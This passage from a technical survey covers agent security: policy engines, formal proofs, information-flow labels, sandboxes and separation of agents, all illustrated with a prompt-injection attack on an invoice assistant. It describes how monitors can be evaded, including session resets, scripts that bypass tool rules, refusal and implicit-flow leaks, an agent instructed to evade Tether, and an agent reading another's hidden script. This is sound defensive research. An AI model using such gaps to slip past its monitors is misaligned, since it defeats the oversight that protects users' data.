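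Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as a product description that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product. It also does not cover harm caused only by the text the agent writes.

### Rules about earlier calls

Like the access matrix, the policy doesn't stop the leak through the text of a supplier email, because Cedar evaluates each request separately and has no record that the assistant has read the bank file. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that AWS released in August 2026. Dogwood's rules can also refer to earlier tool calls. A rule can depend on whether a call happened within a certain period, how often it happened, or what its amounts add up to.

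AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and quantity within the past hour. In another AWS example, an agent may transfer money only to an account it looked up within the past hour. The owner of the small firm could similarly forbid the assistant from emailing suppliers once it has read the bank file.

That rule would stop the leak, but it would also stop the letters about mismatched invoices, because the assistant has to read the bank file to find the mismatches. Dogwood's history shows that the assistant read the file, but not whether the email includes any of its contents.

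Rules that depend on earlier calls can also fail in ways that single-call rules cannot. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total and requests three $2,000 transfers at the same time. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when the engine checks each request, so all three pass. If it adds up requested transfers, the engine refuses the third.

AWS keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session identifier. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls therefore resets in a new session. By the same logic, an assistant that could choose its own identifier could read the bank file in one session and write to the supplier in another.

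Dogwood's rules about history also lack the automated analysis that Cedar offers. InfoQ reports that this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

### What has been proved about an agent and its monitor

Analysing a policy shows which calls it allows, but not what an attacker can learn from an agent that runs under it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) addresses the second question with computer-checked definitions and proofs.

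Dongol defines an agent's security relative to a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if no injection lets an attacker tell apart two possible values of the user's data that no input to the reference agent could tell apart. For example, an assistant might tell anyone who asks for a meeting when its user is free. An injection that makes it send the calendar passes this test, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained the same calendar, but one that makes it send a password reset code fails, because no input would make the reference agent reveal the code. A stricter definition, under which nothing the attacker receives could depend on the user's data, would rule out this assistant and many other useful agents.

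The main result concerns a monitor with a fence, which withdraws tools from the agent when the agent first reads untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the fence covers every tool that an injection could call and the monitor never gives those tools back. If the fence comes after the first untrusted read, an injected call can leak data before the fence takes effect.

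The proof treats each injection as a single tool call and assumes that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. A model that tries again because the monitor refused its first attempt is therefore outside the theorem. The attacker can observe the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing, and the proof does not treat a difference in the number of messages as a leak by itself. It also depends on seven conditions about the system:

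- A trusted program carries out the plan, so the model cannot skip or change a step.
- The model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, which decides one request at a time.
- Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- A refused request has no effect that the attacker can observe.
- The attacker cannot observe the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
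- A new session erases everything the model has kept from untrusted text.
- The attacker cannot write to any source that the plan trusts.

An agent whose memory lasts across sessions violates the sixth condition. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders violates the seventh if the plan treats the calendar as trusted.

The theory's largest restriction is that a planner must fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. The theory does not cover agents whose model chooses every call, such as Codex in the loop that Bolin describes, because they have no such plan to compare with.

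A fence can also make a task impossible. The invoice assistant has to email the accountant after reading the invoices, and a fence on the email tool would prevent that. The definition doesn't account for this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too. As Dongol notes, a monitor that refuses everything is relatively secure, so designers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its work.

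An approval can let an agent use a tool after reading untrusted text. If the user approves the next email without specifying its contents, an attacker can use injected instructions to make the agent send private data in it. Approving the exact email prevents this, but an attacker who can observe when the agent sends messages may still learn whether the private data matches the approved text.

### Code that makes no declared call

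All of these guarantees depend on the agent acting through tools whose effects the monitor can identify. This condition fails when one of the tools runs code. If the invoice assistant writes a script that contacts the attacker's server directly, the only declared call is a request to run the script, so the rules about email never apply.

The owner of the small firm can leave the code tool out of the policy, and default deny will then block every script. This doesn't work for a coding agent, which has to run code.

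*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the written policy but applies it to what a command does. Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, so changes don't reach the real files. It records the command's requests to the operating system, and a local proxy holds any network traffic. Tether translates this record into actions of 11 types, such as reading, copying or uploading a file, and checks each action against the policy. If the policy allows all of them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

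Tether also keeps state between commands:

S = (T, P, σ)

Here σ gives the label of each file and network address, T is the label of what the agent has read, and P is the agent's privilege level. The secrecy labels, from lowest to highest, are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. Reading a file raises T to the file's label if that is higher. A copy of a file gets at least the original's label. The agent may send a file to an outside address only if T and the file's label are both Public.

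In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent uploads a harmless report to GitHub, overwrites the report with a sensitive inventory, and repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the report now has the inventory's label. It would still block the second upload if the agent had passed the inventory through several temporary files. Dogwood keeps no labels on files, so its rules can follow data only through a fixed number of steps.

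Copying the inventory leaves T unchanged because its contents never reach the model, so the agent can still upload other public files. The invoice assistant would benefit less because it has to read the bank file itself. That raises T, and Tether's rule would then block the letters to suppliers, as the Dogwood rule did.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They proved that adding a permit rule can never override a denial, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. They also proved seven properties of the policy they tested, for runs of any length, including that data labeled Secret never leaves the local network.

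These proofs cover only the steps after Tether has translated the command's behaviour into actions. Sistla and colleagues could test the translation but not prove it correct, and early versions had gaps. On ten tasks, an agent instructed to evade Tether succeeded in 40% of attempts against the first version and in none against the third.

For the main evaluation, they replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which coding agents do ordinary software work, sometimes with a hidden harmful task. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command:

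| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked (%) | Harmless runs blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100 | 4.7 |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6 | 9.7 |
| Auto Mode, with Tether's policy | 89.2 | 3.5 |

Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs. Most of its 74 false alarms involved unrequested edits to protected files. Another 17 came from commands such as a text search of the whole disk, which opens secret files even if the agent needs nothing from them. Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts, whose effects were not apparent from the command.

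The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether can trace every action. Among the other runs that the researchers could replay, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required a judgement about content, such as whether a change to a permitted file was malicious. A further 36.3% and 71.5% used background processes or databases, which Tether can block but not yet trace. The researchers also refined their policy by testing drafts on benchmark runs, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

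### Combining the two layers

Tether combines a written policy with a monitor at the edge of the machine. AWS took a similar approach in October 2026 with Strands Box, which places the Dogwood engine inside a sandbox. Sistla and colleagues report that they could not test Strands Box on their benchmarks because it controls a built-in shell and Python but cannot run arbitrary Linux programs.

A simpler combination keeps the two monitors separate and uses each for what it does well. The sandbox denies network access to the shell and every script, and the email tool runs outside the sandbox as the only route to the mail server. Scripts therefore cannot contact the attacker's server, and every email must go through a tool call whose recipient field the policy engine can check.

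For the invoice assistant, this closes the route through code and blocks email to strangers. The assistant can still paste bank data into a permitted email to a supplier, because neither monitor records where the email's text came from.

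## The view that the monitor should follow the data

The letter that leaks the bank data breaks no rule about what the assistant may do. A legitimate letter to the same supplier about a mismatched invoice would differ in where its text came from, but it would use the same tool and recipient field, so a rule about either of those would allow both letters or block both.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls ordinary access control a "gate" because it only allows or denies an agent's request for a resource. Information-flow control also tracks the data after access is granted. The monitor labels data when the agent reads it, carries the label over to whatever the agent makes from that data, and checks the label before anything leaves. Tether's file labels are a simple version of this.

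### Secrecy and integrity labels

A secrecy label records who may learn the data, and an integrity label records whether an attacker could have influenced it. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) take ordered labels from Bell and LaPadula (1973) and Denning (1976), and propose also applying them to the notes in an agent's memory. They argue that code outside the model must assign and check the labels, since an attacker can imitate any marker in the text.

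Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define the labels for agents. They write ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ when data labelled ℓ₁ may flow to a place labelled ℓ₂. With two labels of each kind, the ordering is

public ⊑ secret, and trusted ⊑ untrusted

Public data may enter a secret file, but secret data may not enter a public one. Data is ranked by how restricted it is, so untrusted data ranks above trusted data because it must not steer important actions.

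If the agent derives z from x and y, then z takes the stricter label:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. A summary of a secret document and a public one is therefore labeled secret, and a plan based partly on untrusted text is labeled untrusted.

A secrecy label can also list the permitted readers. The stricter label is then the set of people who may read both sources:

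R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot go to Marco without Alex's approval. Nobody attacked the agent in this example, but the same check would also stop a leak caused by a planted instruction.

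Costa and colleagues describe two tests that the monitor can apply at each tool call:

- Permitted flow: every recipient of the data must be one of its permitted readers.
- Trusted action: the decision to make the call, and the arguments that matter, must derive only from trusted data.

### The invoice task with labels

Suppose the folder holds one invoice, from the attacker. The owner labels the bank file as readable by the owner and the accountant, and the invoice as readable by them and the supplier who sent it. The assistant's context, meaning everything the model has read so far, also has a label, which changes as the task proceeds:

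| Step | Label of the new item | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's request arrives | trusted; anyone | trusted; anyone |
| The assistant reads the invoice | untrusted; owner, accountant, supplier | untrusted; owner, accountant, supplier |
| The assistant reads the bank file | trusted; owner, accountant | untrusted; owner, accountant |
| The assistant writes a summary or a letter | untrusted; owner, accountant | untrusted; owner, accountant |

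Everything the model writes takes the label of its whole context, because nobody can reliably tell which inputs it used. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) note in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that tracing an output to its sources would require solving information-flow tracking for neural networks. Unlike the text matching in KAIROS, this cautious rule still works if the assistant re-encodes the bank data.

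*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a tool send data out if the call passes either test. Under that rule, the summary may go to the accountant, who is a permitted reader. The letter to the supplier fails both tests, so the bank data is not sent. Requiring calls to pass both tests would also block the summary, because the assistant has read an untrusted invoice.

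The monitor blocks both the honest letter and the leak because they come from a context that contains the bank file. To send the letter, the assistant has to keep that file out of the context it writes from, or someone has to relax a label.

### Planning apart from untrusted text

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, in which the planning model that calls tools never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads it instead, so a planted instruction can mislead that model but cannot make it send anything.

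It can still return a false value, such as the attacker's address in place of the accountant's. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore adds labels to the pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how it works:

1. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. Where the program needs something from an untrusted document, it calls the quarantined model, which returns structured data.
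3. Each value has tags that record its sources and its permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

For the invoice task, the program might read the invoice, extract the amount, look for it in the bank file and email the result to the accountant. The planted instruction cannot add a line to this program. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) proposes a related check on the code before it runs.

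A program written in advance cannot handle a task whose steps are in a document, such as Alice's to-do list. In Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, the model chooses each call after seeing the previous result, as in the usual agent loop. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES substitutes the contents, with their label, when it makes the call.

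If the planning model needs to know what a variable contains, it can open the variable, which raises the label of its context and limits what it may do afterwards. It can instead ask the quarantined model a question and restrict the answer to, for example, yes or no. FIDES includes that restriction in the answer's label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse free text, because a single bit is too small to hold an instruction.

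This lets the assistant send the honest letter. It asks the quarantined model whether the invoice matches the bank file, accepts only yes or no, and sends a standard letter if the answer is no. The supplier learns one bit about the bank file, and the planted instruction can at most flip that bit.

Letting the quarantined model write the letter after reading both documents would be riskier, because the planted instruction could make the model include the account balances. The permitted-flow test would catch this, but a policy that checks only whether the decision and the recipient are trusted would miss it, because it ignores the source of the letter's text.

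### FIDES in tests and in products

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against the undefended agent, 152 injections succeeded. Against FIDES with its policy checks, none did. Without the checks, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the planning model from opening a variable and obeying the text inside. The share of tasks completed without an attack was, in percent:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
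|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and checks, nothing hidden | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted data restored some of the performance lost to the checks, except on the travel tasks, where GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were refusals the policy was designed to produce, because those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

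The zero result came from a test in which the researchers had marked every field where AgentDojo plants an injection as untrusted. It therefore shows that FIDES enforces correct labels, but not whether an ordinary owner would label the right things.

These models are now old, but the design has moved into Microsoft's products. Microsoft reports experimental support, which users have to switch on, in the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI. The GitHub server that supplies the agent's tools can label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds is not allowed to post publicly. This stops an attack in which a stranger uses a bug report to tell the agent to copy private code into a public comment.

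Coverage is incomplete. Copilot CLI enforces policies for selected GitHub tools and does not yet support other tool servers. Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels to existing servers, but for each tool someone has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that propagates labels, and write or choose a policy. *APPA* (2026) tries to reduce that work by letting developers annotate tools gradually, but its guarantees extend only as far as the annotations.

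### Distrusting the model's provider

FIDES and CaMeL trust the planning model and the user's request, and KAIROS trusts the company that serves the model. GAAP, the system presented in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026), trusts none of these. It treats the model provider like any other outside party, which may receive private data only with the user's permission.

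GAAP keeps private values in a database on the user's side and gives the model only their names, such as "date of birth". The model writes a program that uses those names. GAAP analyses which private data could reach each outside call, then runs the program and fills in the values. If the program would send an item to a party for the first time, GAAP asks the user whether to allow it and stores the answer.

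GAAP also keeps a log of past disclosures. Suppose an agent checks its user in for a flight and gives the airline a passport number. A week later, the agent fetches the booking confirmation and forwards it to someone else. The confirmation is a new document from the airline, but it may contain the passport number, so GAAP treats it as if it does. Annotations can narrow this assumption, for instance by specifying that a service never returns a password. GAAP relies on these annotations being correct, so a leak could go undetected if one is wrong.

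Stanley and colleagues tested three attacks on 20 tasks with GPT-5, and none succeeded against GAAP. In one attack, an injection swapped the user's phone number for their social security number. A language model that judged each call missed every instance, as did Conseca, which has an isolated model write policies from trusted context. The social security number looked harmless in an email, but GAAP had tracked where it came from. This attack applied to only a tenth of the tasks, so the comparison covers very few cases.

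Agents with GAAP completed 76.0% of these tasks, compared with 81.0% for an undefended agent. On AgentDojo the figures were 64.6% and 80.1%. GAAP also interrupted the user with questions 39 times over the 20 tasks, or 58 times if it did not save the answers between tasks.

For the invoice task, the program could match amounts in ordinary code, without showing the bank file to any model. GAAP would then prompt the owner for permission before sending the supplier anything derived from the bank file. But a stored permission covers a data item and a recipient, not a particular message. If the owner approved the honest letter without choosing "just once", GAAP would let through a later letter full of account balances without prompting again. GAAP also protects only secrecy, so it would not stop an injection that made the assistant delete the invoices.

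### What a refusal reveals

Monitors usually notify an agent when they refuse a request, so that it can continue with the task, but the refusal can itself reveal information. Suppose an injection makes an agent request a colleague's disciplinary record, and the monitor returns a message that the record is protected. The agent hasn't read the record, but it can now email an outsider that the record exists. Ordinary labels don't track this leak, because a refused call returns no data to label. Dongol's proof excludes the problem by assuming that a refused request has no effect the attacker can observe.

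*Causality Laundering* addresses it with the Agentic Reference Monitor, the proxy between model and tools described earlier. The monitor builds a graph of tool calls, their results and the fields of those results. Each item has one of five trust levels, from tool descriptions at the bottom to the operator's instructions at the top, and a call is only as trusted as the least trusted item it depends on. The graph also includes refused calls, each linked to the next call the agent makes. The monitor refuses any call that can be reached from a refused call through such a link.

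The evaluation used three hand-built scenarios, each designed around one feature of the graph. The monitor blocked all three. A simpler version, which only checked whether a value had appeared before, blocked none. The results show that the graph can represent the leak, but they don't measure the rate of false alarms.

The rule seems likely to cause false alarms. If the monitor refused the assistant's letter to the supplier and the next call sent the summary to the accountant, the monitor would refuse that too. Taken literally, the published algorithm would then link that refusal to the call after it, and so on. The rule can also miss a leak that the agent delays or spreads over several steps.

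A more modest measure is to explain less to the agent. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), the component that checks outgoing content returns only "safe" or "blocked", so the agent learns that its content was refused but not why.

### Implicit flows

A program can also reveal a secret without copying it. If the assistant emails a supplier only when the firm's balance exceeds a threshold, the email's arrival reveals something about the balance, whatever the email contains. This is an implicit flow, in which the secret determines what the program does.

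CaMeL catches the simple case, because the decision to send depends on a secret value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies a case it misses. A program can start with a public flag and change it only inside a branch that depends on the secret. If the program takes the branch, CaMeL raises the flag's label. If the program skips the branch, the label stays public, but the unchanged flag still reveals information about the secret. This is the limit Schneider identified, since a monitor that follows only one run cannot label an assignment that didn't happen in that run.

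They also found a leak outside the interpreter. When a run fails, CaMeL tries again with a new program, and no label covers this loop. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one bit about a secret, and enough repetitions can reveal all of it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL's interpreter to several agents, so it can miss the same implicit flows. It also lets untrusted data choose among the branches that the planner wrote, so the data can change what the agent does within the plan.

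Costa and colleagues deliberately leave implicit flows out of FIDES's guarantee. They argue that a monitor would in effect have to forbid every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret to stop all such flows. They accept that an observer may learn a little from the order of the agent's calls. Their model also excludes timing and other covert channels.

Garby and colleagues show that a stronger guarantee is possible. They designed a small programming language for agents in which every value, including the conversation with the model, has a label. They proved that changing the secret inputs cannot change the probabilities of the public outputs, though an observer may still learn something when a run fails to finish. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes during a run, unless the program uses an explicit command to relax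 a label. An agent they built in the language resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

### Label creep

Labels become stricter as an agent works, and the basic rules never loosen them. Suppose the folder holds invoices from two suppliers, and each supplier may read only its own. Once the assistant has read both sets, only the owner and the accountant may read what it writes, so it can no longer write to either supplier, even before it opens the bank file. This is called label creep, and in a long task it can leave an agent unable to send anything to anyone.

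One remedy is to divide the work among several agents, so that each picks up fewer labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated more than 9,000 abstract tasks on teams of agents linked in different ways. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced the stricter of two labels or ran under it. This share was lower when agents were linked directly, because any agent that relayed a message also picked up its label. Across nine arrangements, the correlation between the density of links and this share was −0.96.

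Larger teams did better too, but they have more links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. The owner could have one agent that reads the bank file and another that writes to suppliers.

Even the ideal arrangement, in which agents had exactly the links their task required, did not remove the loss. The simulation used no language models and counted labels rather than failed tasks, so it does not show how much work real agents would fail to finish. But no arrangement of agents can help when a single output actually depends on secret data, as the supplier's letter does.

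Another remedy is to label the model's output less cautiously. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that estimates which inputs influenced an answer and regenerates it from those alone, so the new answer needs only those inputs' labels. FIDES does not use this method but could accommodate it.

### Declassification and endorsement

When a task requires releasing something derived from secret data, someone has to relax its secrecy label. This deliberate, authorised step is called declassification. Its counterpart for integrity is endorsement, which lets the agent treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted.

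A release rule can specify what the agent may release, who may authorise the release, and where and when it may happen. In *Agent libOS* (2026), each approval covers one release of one exact text, from particular versions of its sources, to one recipient. The owner could approve the honest letter this way, and the assistant could not use that approval to send a letter with the balances in it. No monitor controls what the supplier does with the letter afterwards.

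A broader rule is convenient but harder to audit. FIDES can let yes-or-no answers through on the grounds that they reveal little, although its evaluation did not use this option. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell on a given run whether such an answer is the harmless release the designer intended or a real leak.

Kolluri and colleagues leave declassification out of their agent, Prudentia, which builds on FIDES. They argue that whether private data may go out depends too much on the situation, so the user should approve individual calls instead. They do include endorsement, so if an untrusted email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

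That single decision matters more than any of the ten approvals. If the email also contained a planted instruction, the user would have endorsed it along with the list. Prudentia's rules determine when to ask the user, so an attacker cannot skip the question, but the protection still depends on how carefully the user reads.

### The cost in completed tasks

Estimates of how much information-flow control reduces task completion vary widely. In tests by Hempel and colleagues, CaMeL completed less than half as many AgentDojo tasks as an undefended agent. When Stanley and colleagues ran it with GPT-5 and let it write its program up to ten times, it completed 71.0%, compared with 80.1% for an undefended agent. With one attempt it completed 64.6%, which may be the more realistic figure, since further attempts can repeat a payment or an email. The policy also affects completion, and Garby and colleagues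 report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its completion rate on the banking tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues accept that such defences can reduce task completion by up to 30%, but argue that the usual comparison is unfair. It sets a defended agent that works alone against an undefended agent that, in practice, would ask a person to approve every important action. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent finished without human help, using OpenAI's o3-mini:

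| Agent | Tasks completed without human help (%) |
|---|---|
| No labels; a person approves every consequential action | 24.3 |
| Labels and checks, nothing hidden | 35.5 |
| FIDES | 50.1 |
| Prudentia | 59.1 |

Prudentia does better than FIDES because it gives its planning model the policies and the label of the model's own context, so the model can avoid opening a variable that would block a later step. Labels also reduced the approvals needed for the tasks the agents completed, from about 48 without labels to 32 with labels alone and 19 with FIDES.

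The comparison favours labels only if the alternative is a person who checks every consequential action. Many people let their agents run without asking, and each refusal adds a burden they did not have before. The researchers also counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that the person would always agree. For the invoice assistant, the count would include approval of the honest letter to the supplier, which the owner would have to read closely enough to notice a bank balance in it.

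## The view that agents should share nothing by default

Information-flow labels let an agent read data from several parties and then limit what the agent may do with it. A simpler approach keeps the parties' data apart from the start. If two agents, users or sessions have no file, memory or other object that both can reach, neither can read the other's data, corrupt it or plant instructions in it. If they need to exchange something later, someone has to create a shared object on purpose, and the system can record who allowed it.

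Suppose the accountant takes over the invoice matching and runs two assistants, one for the owner's firm and one for another client. Both use the same folders and memory. The attacker sends the other client an invoice with a planted instruction to send out every bank file the assistant can find. If that client's assistant obeys, the owner's bank file leaks too, even though the owner's firm never dealt with the attacker. The assistant could also save a note that one of the owner's suppliers has a new bank account, and the owner's assistant would load that note the next day. Under a no-sharing default, each assistant can access only its own client's files and notes, so neither attack reaches the owner's firm.

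### The separation kernel

Operating systems already keep programs apart in this way, giving each running program, or process, its own memory. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) that even programs that run one after another in a single script can exchange results only through explicit channels such as temporary files.

Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, proposed making separation the only job of a security kernel, the trusted core of an operating system. Designers at the time built kernels to enforce one secrecy policy across the whole machine, but some ordinary programs could not work under it. A print spooler, for example, had to read files at every secrecy level and delete them after printing, but the policy forbade the deletion. Designers exempted such programs from the policy and then had to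 trust them as well as the kernel.

Rushby instead imagined giving each user a private computer, with dedicated lines to shared file and printer servers. Only the servers would need to enforce a policy, and each would run a single program with a specific job, which is easier to check. A separation kernel reproduces this arrangement on one machine and contains no policy of its own about who may learn what. Each component runs as if it had its own computer, and information passes between components only along lines the designer provided.

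The verifier then has to prove that no communication lines exist besides the permitted ones. Rushby's method is to "cut" the permitted lines. If components A and B can communicate, they must share some object X that A can write and B can read. The verifier replaces X with X₁ wherever A refers to it and with X₂ wherever B does. If A and B are now completely isolated, X was the only channel between them.

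Isolation in turn rests on six conditions. Let r(s) be the part of the machine's state s that component Red can observe, and b(s) the part that component Black can observe. When the kernel runs an operation for Red and the state changes from s to s′, two of the conditions require that

r(s′) = op(r(s)) and b(s′) = b(s)

Here op is what the operation would do on a computer that Red had to itself. Red therefore gets the same result as it would alone, and nothing changes for Black. The other four conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of Red's next operation.

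Rushby's example of a working separation kernel took up only about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. Its designers kept it small by fixing the number of components in advance, letting each run until it gave up the processor, and banning devices that write directly to memory. A platform that starts and stops agents all day can't fix as much in advance. Agents on one machine also share its processor, so they could pass information through the machine's load, which Lampson listed as a covert channel.

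### Private workspaces

For an agent, the closest equivalent to a private computer is a private workspace that doesn't contain other agents' files. Merely hiding those files is weaker, as Xie (2026) found in *Forage V2* with a pair of agents. One agent, the planner, writes a script to collect data, and the other, the evaluator, writes a script to measure how complete the collection is. Neither should read the other's script, because an evaluator that has read the planner's script may check only the places the planner searched.

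Xie's first system hid each script under a file name that directory listings normally leave out. During early work on the second version, a log showed that one agent had found and read the other's script. The damage outlasted the run because both agents write down lessons for later runs, and the agent that read the script recorded what it had seen as if it were ordinary experience.

Xie then gave each agent its own directory, plus a shared area for the data, the scores, the required format and the lessons. The file system that each agent can access no longer contains the other agent's script. But the lessons are still a shared object in Rushby's sense. The harness puts an index of them into both agents' prompts, so a false lesson from one agent could mislead the other.

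Memory can be divided in the same way. Pirch and colleagues suggest that the software around the model keep a separate session history and tool workspace for each user.

### A fresh context for each tool result

Separation can also apply inside a single agent. In the usual agent loop, a planted instruction stays in the context for the rest of the task. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on undefended agents in AgentDojo. In tasks with four rounds of tool calls, injections succeeded 60.5% of the time if they arrived in the first round, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and never in the fourth. Late injections may succeed less often partly because the agent has few steps left to carry them out.

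AgentSys keeps raw tool results out of the main agent's context:

1. Before calling a tool, the main agent declares the fields it wants back, such as an invoice number and an amount.
2. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and fills in the fields. It has neither the user's request nor the main agent's history.
3. The main agent receives the completed fields, and the system discards the worker's context.
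4. If the worker needs another tool, a further worker handles that result. A separate model must first approve any call that could change something outside. If it refuses, the system removes text that looks like instructions from the result and the worker tries again.

Some products already have part of this design. According to *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025), each subagent in Claude Code has its own context and a restricted set of tools.

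Wen and colleagues tested the parts of AgentSys separately, using GPT-4o-mini:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Tasks completed without attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.66 | 63.54 |
| Separate contexts only | 2.19 | 56.10 |
| Approval and text removal only | 8.62 | 62.49 |
| AgentSys in full | 0.78 | 64.36 |

Separate contexts alone stopped most attacks, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. Adding the other parts of the system recovered those tasks. The full system's completion rate is less than one percentage point higher than the undefended agent's, which is too small a difference to count as an improvement.

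A worker's reply to the main agent is more limited than a full document, but it can still carry an instruction because a text field can hold any text the attacker wrote. The main agent also accepts any valid structured data, whether or not it has the declared fields, so a misled worker could return more than the main agent asked for.

### Messages through a broker

Rushby and Randell observe in *A Distributed Secure System* that people generally want to share secrets, but only under tight control. One way to control sharing between separated agents is to send every message through a broker, a trusted program that acts for agents that have no direct access.

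*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) applies this default to assistants that run apps from other companies. When all the apps share one context, a ride-hailing app can include an instruction telling the assistant to inflate a rival's fares whenever the user compares prices. IsolateGPT gives each app its own model instance and context. A central hub forwards the user's requests to the right app. Apps can send requests to each other only through the hub, in a defined format and with the user's permission.

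On benchmarks from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, IsolateGPT could do everything an unprotected version could, and it took less than 30% longer for three-quarters of the requests. When Wen and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, but even with no attack present the agent completed only 6.25% of tasks, compared with 63.54% when undefended. They attribute the low completion rate to rigid execution paths. Some of the gap may come from adapting the system to a benchmark its designers did not use, but a figure that low suggests that strict separation can prevent a lot of ordinary work.

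Even a working broker can't guarantee that a permitted message carries no hidden data. Rushby discusses a device that encrypts data before it enters a network. The data must pass through the encryption unit, but the packet headers, which hold addressing information, travel on a direct line around it. A "censor" on that line checks that the traffic looks like genuine headers. Rushby argues only that a fairly simple censor can reduce illicit communication to an acceptable level. Messages between agents are often in ordinary language, which leaves far more room to hide data than a packet header does.

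### Grants to share

A no-sharing default also needs a way to make exceptions. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose a trusted layer between agents and their models, tools and storage, with a rule they call "default private, explicit sharing". An agent's memory is private unless someone authorises sharing in one of three ways:

- a list of the agents that may read a particular item;
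- a workspace for a particular task;
- an export that a person approves.

AgentKernel never shares highly sensitive memory automatically, and it keeps a separate record of each agent's access to shared items. When two agents A and B need to work together, it issues a temporary token with permissions

S ⊆ S_A ∩ S_B

where S_A and S_B are the most that each agent may ever do. The token therefore gives neither agent a new permission, and it expires when either agent stops.

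If the two clients had a joint tax question, the accountant could open a workspace containing one document from each client. Both assistants could read those two documents, but the bank files would stay outside the workspace.

Zou and colleagues support their guarantees with arguments about the design rather than measurements. Like the arguments for other monitors, these assume that agents cannot bypass the monitor, for example by using a database password left where they can read it.

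### The audience rule

Separate workspaces do not help when a single assistant talks to several people and should remember what each has told it. Many products divide memory by user or session. But Liu (2026) notes in *Authorization Before Context* that a tag with a user's name does not show whether the assistant learned something in a private chat with that user or in a group.

Liu's solution is to store each fact m with its audience Aud(m), the set of people who were present when the assistant recorded it. Let V(C) be the set of people present in the current conversation C. The assistant may recall the fact only if

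V(C) ⊆ Aud(m)

The system recalls a fact only if everyone now present was in that fact's audience. It applies this test before it builds the prompt, so the model never receives an excluded fact. Recalled facts cause no label creep, because everyone in the conversation was already entitled to them.

Suppose the accountant uses one assistant to chat with both clients, and has other clients as well. The owner of the firm mentions its bank balance in a private chat. Later, in a group chat with the owner and the other client, the accountant mentions a tax deadline. The accountant belongs to every audience because the accountant is the assistant's principal.

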